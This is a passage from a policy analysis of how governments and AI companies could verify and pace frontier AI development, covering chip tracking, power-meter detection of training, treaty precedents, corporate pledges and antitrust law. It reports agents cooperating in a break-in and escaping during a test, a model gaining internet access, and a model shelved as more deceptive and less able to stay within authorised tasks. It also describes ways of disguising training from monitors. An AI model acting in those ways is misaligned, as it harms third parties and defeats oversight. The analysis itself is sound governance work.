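A company might want to finish such a run in three months, which would take about 140,000 B200s and 280 megawatts. A cheater willing to take a year would need only 35,000 B200s and 70 megawatts. A site that size would be easy to spot in satellite images if nobody tried to hide it. But its chips would be equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites equivalent to between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

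As algorithms improve, reaching a given level of ability takes less computing each year. The table assumes, as Scher and colleagues do, that the amount falls threefold each year. It shows what a secret project would need to match a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today, if the project had a year and used only B200s.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 35,000 | 70 MW |
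| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 12,000 | 23 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 3,900 | 8 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 | 2.6 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 430 | 0.9 MW |

The site's power requirement drops below 10 megawatts after about 21 months. At Barnett's highest estimate, a 60-fold rate, this would take less than six months. Newer chips would reduce the requirement further. A cheater who wanted to go well beyond today's models would need more power, but even a tenfold larger run gives inspectors only about two extra years at the slower rate.

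Governments could look for missing chips as well as suspicious buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, though it located the data centres of only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If those were about as fast as H100s, they could do a dozen secret year-long training runs of 10²⁷ operations. But they are scattered among many owners, so the danger is smaller.

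Violations of the strict treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would be harder to detect, because it bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. About 80 H100s could exceed that limit in a year, and satellites would not detect so few chips, so enforcement depends on knowing where nearly every chip is. This helps explain the draft's much lower limit on unmonitored hardware, since 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

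### Tracking the chips

New chips are much easier to track than old ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today and for some years to come, because a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret.

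No such international registry exists, but the United States is close to requiring a partial version for its own exports. The Chip Security Act would require sellers to provide some means of showing whether their advanced AI chips have been smuggled. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed several methods, including on-site audits, certificates from American owners and location checks over the internet. In a location check, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away.

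The chip industry's trade association called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing. On December 3, the last senator whose approval the bill needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measure will probably become law.

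The Chip Security Act would still be a poor substitute for a treaty. Washington would learn where exported American chips were, but Beijing would learn nothing about chips inside the United States, and neither would learn about the chips Huawei makes in China. The blogger Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also points out that the March version of the bill describes the audits only as "periodic". An owner who knows when auditors are coming can move the chips beforehand. Nuclear inspectors rely on surprise to prevent similar evasion.

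### Watching what known chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues divide the methods into six "layers", each of which could in principle check a whole agreement:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that copy the data passing between chips
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
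- interviews with staff
- spying

**Security features inside the chips** could reveal the most. A chip that runs only approved software could keep a signed record of its work, which inspectors would check without seeing the secrets in it. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced some of the necessary features. The UK AI Security Institute used some of them in a pilot programme of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues expect that determined owners could hack the current versions. Each government would also have to trust chips designed by the other side's companies, or find a way to check the design for back doors.

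**Devices outside the chips** avoid part of that problem, because inspectors can build and guard their own equipment. One method is to copy some of the traffic between chips, repeat a sample of the declared work on a trusted computer and check whether the results match. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot of this method on one rack of Nvidia chips, and a separate test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such equipment and publishes the failures. Amodo builds the hardware, so it has a commercial reason for optimism. Success on one rack also would not by itself show that the method works in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

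A simpler way to detect training is to measure a building's power use. During training, chips compute, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. When no one tried to disguise the training, the program detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

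Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective one hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute samples. Over a whole day, the meter still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs, with false alarms in one run in a thousand. In small experiments, the disguise also raised the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267%. A cheat might accept the extra computing, but would need a larger data centre, which would be easier to find.

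These are excellent results for such a cheap device, but all the power readings were simulated. Other work with a regular cycle can cause false alarms, and the method detects only training in which all the chips run in sync. It also works only if inspectors have already found the building.

People are the most readily available source of evidence of cheating. Countries have long experience with interviews, informers and spies, none of which require a new kind of chip. Iraq hid much of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. Such defections are hard to plan for. Whether a whistleblower comes forward depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal or frightened they are.

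Physical inspection can make up for some of the missing technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote that many of the ideal tools were not yet feasible, but that access to data centres could often take their place. Much of this still holds two years later, because most of the tools have only reached pilots and simulations. As a last resort, inspectors could switch off a data centre and check that it stayed off, which requires no advanced technology. But governments are reluctant to give inspectors access because of the trade-off between transparency and security.

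Several mediocre detection methods can combine into a good one. If each of the six layers had a 30% chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, together they would catch it 88% of the time. But a cheat will look for the kind of violation that the fewest layers can detect. If only three could detect a hidden data centre, the chance of catching one would be 66%.

Chinese researchers are working on these questions too. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors published on November 24, discusses three approaches based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and describes the methods as varying in maturity and needing more testing. The joint authorship is a good sign, because each government is more likely to trust equipment its own experts helped design, but it doesn't show that Beijing would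 admit inspectors.

Inspectors also need to detect cheating soon enough for it to matter. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, compared with 12 in the main example. Deterring such a follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring, not the secrets it might expose, so real governments may accept less monitoring than the model suggests.

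### Which limits governments could check

| Limit | Could outsiders check it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs at declared sites | Yes, with close inspection now and less intrusive tools later | Protecting secrets |
| Large training runs at hidden sites | Probably, while they need tens of megawatts | Deliberate concealment and better algorithms |
| Small runs and further training of existing models | Only if nearly every chip is on a register | Eight H100s can do 10²³ operations in a year |
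| Use of existing models | Hardly, outside monitored data centres | A few chips are enough to run a copy |
| Research on algorithms | Hardly | It needs few people and may leave no physical trace |

Scher and colleagues would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ operations, which a single server could exceed in a year. Some writers want cloud computing companies to check their customers, much as banks do to help governments watch for money laundering, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this misses anyone who owns their own chips.

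Baker and colleagues mostly leave small-scale use out of their scheme, which they think is partly an advantage because governments would otherwise have to intrude on ordinary computers. They also suggest that a developer could keep a dangerous model encrypted so that only monitored chips could run it. That might work for a new model that has never left a secure site, but not for models that developers have already released for anyone to download.

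Research on algorithms is even harder to detect. Inspectors can ask where leading researchers work and encourage them to report forbidden projects, but developing a more efficient way to train a model may take only a few people and some small experiments. As AI does more of the research, inspectors may not find even those people and experiments. Power readings from a data centre where AI agents were developing new training methods would look much like those from one serving customers, since both run existing models. The equipment now in development is best at detecting training, but much of the fear about recursive self-improvement concerns what models do between training runs.

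A halt on large training runs is therefore much easier to check than a limit on self-improvement, but it covers only part of the danger. Baker and colleagues don't expect any fixed limit to hold forever. They see verification as a way to control the newest capabilities long enough to understand them and prepare defences, which is a more realistic aim than permanent prevention.

### Four precedents

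Earlier attempts to limit dangerous technology give some idea of what happens when the checking is good, bad or absent.

| | What it would limit | How the parties would check | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines onwards | International ownership or control, with inspections | The Soviet Union rejected it and tested a bomb in 1949 |
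| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | The total tonnage, size and guns of large warships | Spies and newspapers | Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The development, production and storage of biological weapons | No inspections | Still in force, but the Soviet Union broke it for most of two decades |
| US-Soviet missile treaties, from 1972 | Missiles, launchers and later warheads | Satellites, then inspections too | The last, New START, expired in February 2026 |

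The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which, like AI, used many of the same facilities for peaceful and military work. The American officials who did the preparatory work thought that inspecting nationally owned plants would not be enough, so they wanted an international authority to own the most dangerous ones. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. China could make a similar complaint if the United States asked it to open its data centres while keeping chip export controls in place. But China has more to bargain with than the Soviet Union did, and more to give up, because it already builds models within a year of the best American ones, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946.

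**The Washington Naval Treaty** shows that rivals can do without inspectors when the thing they limit is big and slow to build. Battleships took years to finish, usually in the open, and the British navy expected to hear of any new one. Small breaches were harder to spot but mattered little. Coe and Vaynman credit the treaty with restraining large warship construction for over a decade. The largest data centres are almost as conspicuous as battleships, but their purpose is less obvious, and an equally powerful AI system can be built for a third of the cost a year later.

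The same governments failed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers and only close inspection would have revealed the switch. Britain refused such inspections, partly because its weapons stocks had run so low that it didn't want even its French allies to know. Governments kept spending on the weapons that the naval limits left out. A treaty limiting large training runs could similarly push AI developers towards better algorithms and heavier use of existing models.

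**The Biological Weapons Convention** is the most worrying comparison for limiting AI research. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and soon afterwards set up a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the programme was inside an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

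In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, saying that they would expose defence and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheats. AI companies could make the same objection to inspections of their laboratories. Training a frontier model requires far more equipment than growing a pathogen, so a secret programme on that scale would be easier to find. But it might also give a country a decisive advantage, which the secret Soviet biological weapons programme never did.

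The missile treaties are the most hopeful precedent, because governments found ways to ease the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman say that American and Soviet talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972 because satellites could by then count missiles in their silos, so neither side had to admit inspectors.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was harder to verify because it covered missiles on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided that they would expose too many of its own secrets. The final treaty allowed close inspection of fewer places. American engineers also devised a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. The sensor was needed because a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, looked the same from outside as a permitted one,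 the SS-25, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

The vetted computers that Baker and colleagues propose would do for AI what that sensor did for missiles. Verification would be harder for AI, because experts on both sides know how to measure a warhead's physical properties, while no test yet shows conclusively whether an AI model is dangerous. A treaty could instead limit the size of training runs, which both sides can measure, but size is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

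Negotiators narrowed the deal when they couldn't solve the inspection problem. An article in War on the Rocks points out that the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests, the ones that needed intrusive checks. An AI agreement might likewise cover large training runs and leave out algorithms.

Good verification didn't make the missile treaties permanent. Finke considers the 1991 START treaty perhaps the closest precedent for a limit on AI. It was meant to last 15 years, and either side could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The INF Treaty was in force for 31 years but provided for only 13 years of inspections, which ended in 2001. The United States left that treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

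## What competing AI companies have agreed to and done

A handful of American companies could choose to slow down next week, while a treaty between governments could take years to negotiate. The companies have been promising restraint since 2018, so their promises can be compared with what they did when a rival was close behind.

### Two early promises

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit. OpenAI's leaders worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. According to the charter, a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

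Few companies have offered to let a competitor win, but OpenAI can easily avoid keeping its promise. It alone decides whether a rival is value-aligned and how close that rival is to building AGI, so rivals can't rely on the promise. The charter also leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. If Amodei is right that powerful AI is probably only a year or two away, Anthropic might already meet the conditions, yet OpenAI still competes with it. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since its leaders may reject his estimate or think that Anthropic doesn't qualify.

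Anthropic's pledge was more specific. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were, and required stronger safeguards at each level. If its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards, Anthropic would pause training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up. A revision in October 2024 added that Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer was reaching the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards.

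In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its firm commitment to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In its new policy, Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to Time, Anthropic would still consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

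This example strongly supports sceptics of voluntary restraint. The company best known for caution made a demanding promise when AI was weak, then withdrew it as AI became strong because its rivals had not matched it.

### The summer of 2026

In June Anthropic said that a pause by one company alone would do little. The same month, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which asked for a federal law requiring frontier developers to publish regular reports on their models' risks and hire independent evaluators. That week Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5, its first public model in the powerful Mythos class, and it had just filed a draft for a sale of shares, according to The Decoder. Asking for a law required little of Anthropic, and the new model put more pressure on its competitors.

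The break-in at Hugging Face in July led OpenAI to make a real sacrifice. Altman said it was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training, as Axios reported. On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for getting good results. In mid-September its largest planned training run was still on hold while it built new safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

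The 1,134 employees who signed the Pacing the Frontier statement wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace the whole frontier (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and they asked the US government to help develop them. They were careful not to ask their own employers to stop.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In his essay of September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of agents could cooperate on an attack that nobody wanted. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He thought that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before AI reached critical levels of ability, they could greatly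 reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders ongoing access like that of its employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished product.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law requires it.
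3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can verify them.

Companies can't inspect each other's computers, so the evaluators are meant to make later promises believable. They would have desks, entry badges and company laptops. Amodei compared them to the supervisors American regulators place inside large banks, and suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as one possible evaluator. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

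For the second step, he suggested checkpoints. For example, if a model could break into software on its own at a certain rate, its developer would have to show that the model met certain alignment standards before going further. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, companies could also limit their compute, the kinds of training runs they carry out, or how much AI they use to improve AI.

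For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few dangerous uses, testing before release, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a full pause. This is a large change of emphasis from his 2024 plan, in which democracies would first build an overwhelming lead.

### What rivals said and did next

Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with Dario Amodei. "Dario is right," Musk wrote. Altman's reply was the most concrete. He promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also supported the evaluators but warned against letting a handful of companies control the frontier. Alberto noted soon afterwards, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that both governments had rejected a slowdown.

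After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and reviews each model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release.

During that pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI lost the sales the model would have brought in, but released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

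Google, whose AI chief had endorsed the slowdown, released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. Google might otherwise have released them even faster, and it had probably finished much of the work before September, but competitors would have seen no sign in its releases that it was holding back.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

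On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The two-page accord sets out four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
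- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
- A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them.

The accord is useful mainly because it covers companies that had promised less than Anthropic and OpenAI. Journalists and customers can now hold Meta and xAI to a public commitment. But each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard points out that the accord doesn't set a single method of testing. Companies face no penalty for ignoring it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

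None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a developer could double its speed and still satisfy all of them if its controls kept working. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord commits the companies to meet regularly and develop common safety standards. They also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Supporters of regulation could cite that sentence if Congress proposed the same controls, because the companies would find it awkward to call them unreasonable.

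On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and that a safety group said it lacked enforcement power. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. American and Chinese developers build nearly all the models that a common limit on risk would need to cover.

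### The second essay

In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published on November 30, Amodei turned from what companies should promise to what Congress should require. He named five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release, and publication of serious incidents |
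| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or a licensed third party, with power to block release, training or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access close to that of an employee |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build the next one, which an agency could extend |
| Pacing | Power to block a model that reaches a given level of ability without safeguards to match |

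Rules that apply only at release would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents escaped during a test. Under the pacing principle, a developer could go as fast as its safeguards improved. This is close to the stable outcome in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms keep pace with safety research.

Anthropic also took some of these steps on its own. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security and alignment work wasn't good enough by then. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

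These steps have limits. Small-scale research continues during the delay, so Anthropic will probably lose less than six weeks of progress. The steps are also partly meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, which are Anthropic's most valuable property.

The 14-day wait Anthropic is testing is much weaker than the one it wants Congress to impose. If a company finished a frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would remove about 16% of the time in which each model could help build the next. A 60-day wait would remove two-thirds of that time, and a 90-day wait would remove all of it. Older models could still help during the wait.

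### Which acts cost something, and which bind rivals

A company gives up almost nothing by making a **statement**, so a company that had no intention of slowing down could make the same one. A **unilateral sacrifice** is better evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't stop other companies. Only a **binding commitment**, which rivals can't abandon without a penalty, would let a company slow down without having to trust them.

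| Act | Kind | What it cost or required |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter clause, 2018 | Statement | Nothing so far |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | Statement, with a possible cost | Anthropic loosened it in February 2026 |
| Support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis, September 2026 | Statement | Nothing by itself |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September | Unilateral cost | Weeks of work on its best models |
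| OpenAI shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Unilateral cost | A planned release |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Unilateral cost | Some secrecy, though less than they promised |
| White House Accord, September | Shared promise without a penalty | Audits and a board committee |
| Paris Call, November | Shared promise without a penalty | Some testing and warnings |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait, November | Unilateral cost | At least six weeks before main training |
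| Amodei's five principles, November | Proposal | Nothing unless Congress acts, but then it would bind every frontier developer |

No company has made a binding commitment to slow down, but companies have given up more unilaterally than many sceptics would have predicted. OpenAI's promise on evaluators followed Anthropic's within a day, which supports Amodei's claim that companies copy careful practices. But copying has worked best for practices that don't affect a company's place in the race. None of Anthropic's rivals is known to have matched its training delay, though Anthropic announced it only days ago.

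OpenAI's restraint also came mostly after its own systems had misbehaved, and any company might stop to repair a product that had just attacked someone else's computers. Anthropic's delay is a better test of voluntary pacing because no accident forced it.

### Progress sped up anyway

Faster AI progress may make these efforts harder. METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, used the company's internal data to estimate that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

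In a second report, on November 20, METR measured models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For the best public models, this was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was as much as 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR also calculated from OpenAI's data that the company's base models had improved at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

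If that rate of doubling continued, a model's time horizon would grow about tenfold in a year. If a six-week delay stopped all of a company's research, the growth would be about 7.7-fold. That is a meaningful difference, but the system would still be far more capable at the end of the year than at the start.

METR's evidence shows that a company that holds back now gives up more progress than it once would have. If progress is twice as fast, stopping for six weeks loses as much as stopping for twelve used to. The evidence doesn't show that companies broke their September promises, because much of the acceleration came earlier and Anthropic's training delay began only in November.

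METR's finding that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration also supports the case for outside evaluators. On November 10 Anthropic announced that it had met its internal threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but said it was relying more on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress than on what it had seen in current models. Readers can't fully check METR's work because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. An evaluator is still useful under these limits, but rivals have to trust its account of evidence they can't see.

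### Why antitrust law limits a joint slowdown

An American company can slow its AI development on its own, but agreeing with competitors to slow down together may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, to stop rivals from escaping competitive pressure by acting together.

Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or cut output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a pacing agreement could look like a cut in output, since customers would get fewer or weaker products than competition would have produced. If a court saw it that way, even a compelling safety argument would probably not make the agreement legal.

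The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and defended the ban by arguing that cheap work would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, and that an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was unsafe.

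David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that antitrust law allows restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have hurt their own case by talking about slowing down, when they could have talked about developing safety methods together, with later releases as a side effect. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports both views.

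The law therefore treats different kinds of cooperation very differently:

| What rivals do together | Likely legal risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Share details of attacks and software flaws | Low | Federal guidance from 2014 accepts this for cybersecurity |
| Develop common safety tests | Fairly low | Each company still chooses its own timetable |
| Require certain tests before any of them releases a model | Uncertain | It improves safety but may delay products |
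| Cap their compute or delay releases together | High | It resembles a cut in output |
| Obey a limit that the law imposes on each | Very low | The companies haven't agreed anything between themselves |

The least risky forms of cooperation are useful but do the least to slow the race. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says the 2014 guidance doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the speed of development, the abilities of their models or their release dates. In December 2024, the Biden administration withdrew broader federal guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In July 2026, aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reported that officials had not yet replaced them.

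Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. AI companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the commission under President Biden, also saw no need for special treatment.

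Among the antitrust specialists questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the most common view was that AI companies need guidance but no exemption from antitrust law. Several favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it expects to challenge a particular plan. The head of the department's antitrust division has offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. Such guidance could help companies develop tests together, but a department that follows the White House's policy seems unlikely to approve a plan to slow the industry down.

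In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in California on September 18, four subscribers to AI services accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite no internal documents, and they use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

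The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'* illustrates the plaintiffs' argument with carmakers. Four carmakers may each decide independently to add a safety feature before building their next cars. But if they agree not to build faster cars for several years, they could weaken competition, and the plaintiffs object to that kind of agreement. The plaintiffs will still have to prove that an agreement existed, since competitors may express similar opinions in public. Google's four releases in the following weeks would be useful evidence for the defence because they suggest that no agreement bound Google.

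The case is at an early stage. In November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate its part of the case from the rest (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling was procedural. Even a weak lawsuit may make executives more careful about discussing a slowdown with their rivals.

### What regulation could do that promises can't

A law would avoid much of the antitrust problem because each company would be obeying the government rather than making an agreement with its competitors. American law also generally allows rivals to lobby together, so companies can jointly ask Congress for a speed limit that they might not be allowed to set themselves.

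A law would also cover developers that don't want to slow down, which is why Amodei in September called regulation of all US frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing". It could impose the kind of common limit that works best in Gan's model of three labs, without requiring any company to slow down first.

The US government already has some power to limit the pace of AI development. Over the summer, it used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and it delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Fortune reported. Those orders applied to particular models and came with few published rules, so they are a poor template for a fair speed limit, but they show that the companies comply with government orders. The AI Futures Project argues that the government could require American developers to pace themselves today with very little preparation.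 In *How to pace the US frontier*, it suggests that domestic rules may be a good place to start, before international ones.

Regulation works only if officials can tell whether a company is complying. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that a determined company couldn't evade. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and keeps a different one as its real policy. Companies might similarly give inspectors reports that meet every formal requirement but reveal very little. Embedded evaluators are therefore more valuable, but only if the law gives them rights that the company can't withdraw.

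Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan has a single point of failure. He says Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who could shut it down. The concern is serious, but published criteria and a right to appeal to the courts would reduce the danger, and Amodei does want agencies to follow a defined procedure before they block a model.

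### The cartel objection

Many critics think the proposals would mainly protect the companies making them. A cartel raises its members' profits by having them compete less. Training new models is extremely expensive, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that a slowdown would let the leading developers spend less on it without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them. OpenAI's revenue reached a record in the second quarter of 2026, but its costs grew faster.

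The article compares evaluators to the published freight rates that American railway cartels once lobbied for, which made it harder for members to offer secret discounts. A safety agreement and a cartel both need a way to catch members who cheat, so the monitoring that makes pacing credible would also help companies keep prices high or products weak. Telling the two apart means looking beyond the inspections to who sets the limits, whether new companies can enter the market, and whether the time gained goes into safety work.

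Smaller developers share the suspicion. According to the Los Angeles Times, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, said that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". The French developer Mistral accused incumbents of seeking regulation that favours them. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they accept that companies need some way to discuss safety until the US government takes the lead.

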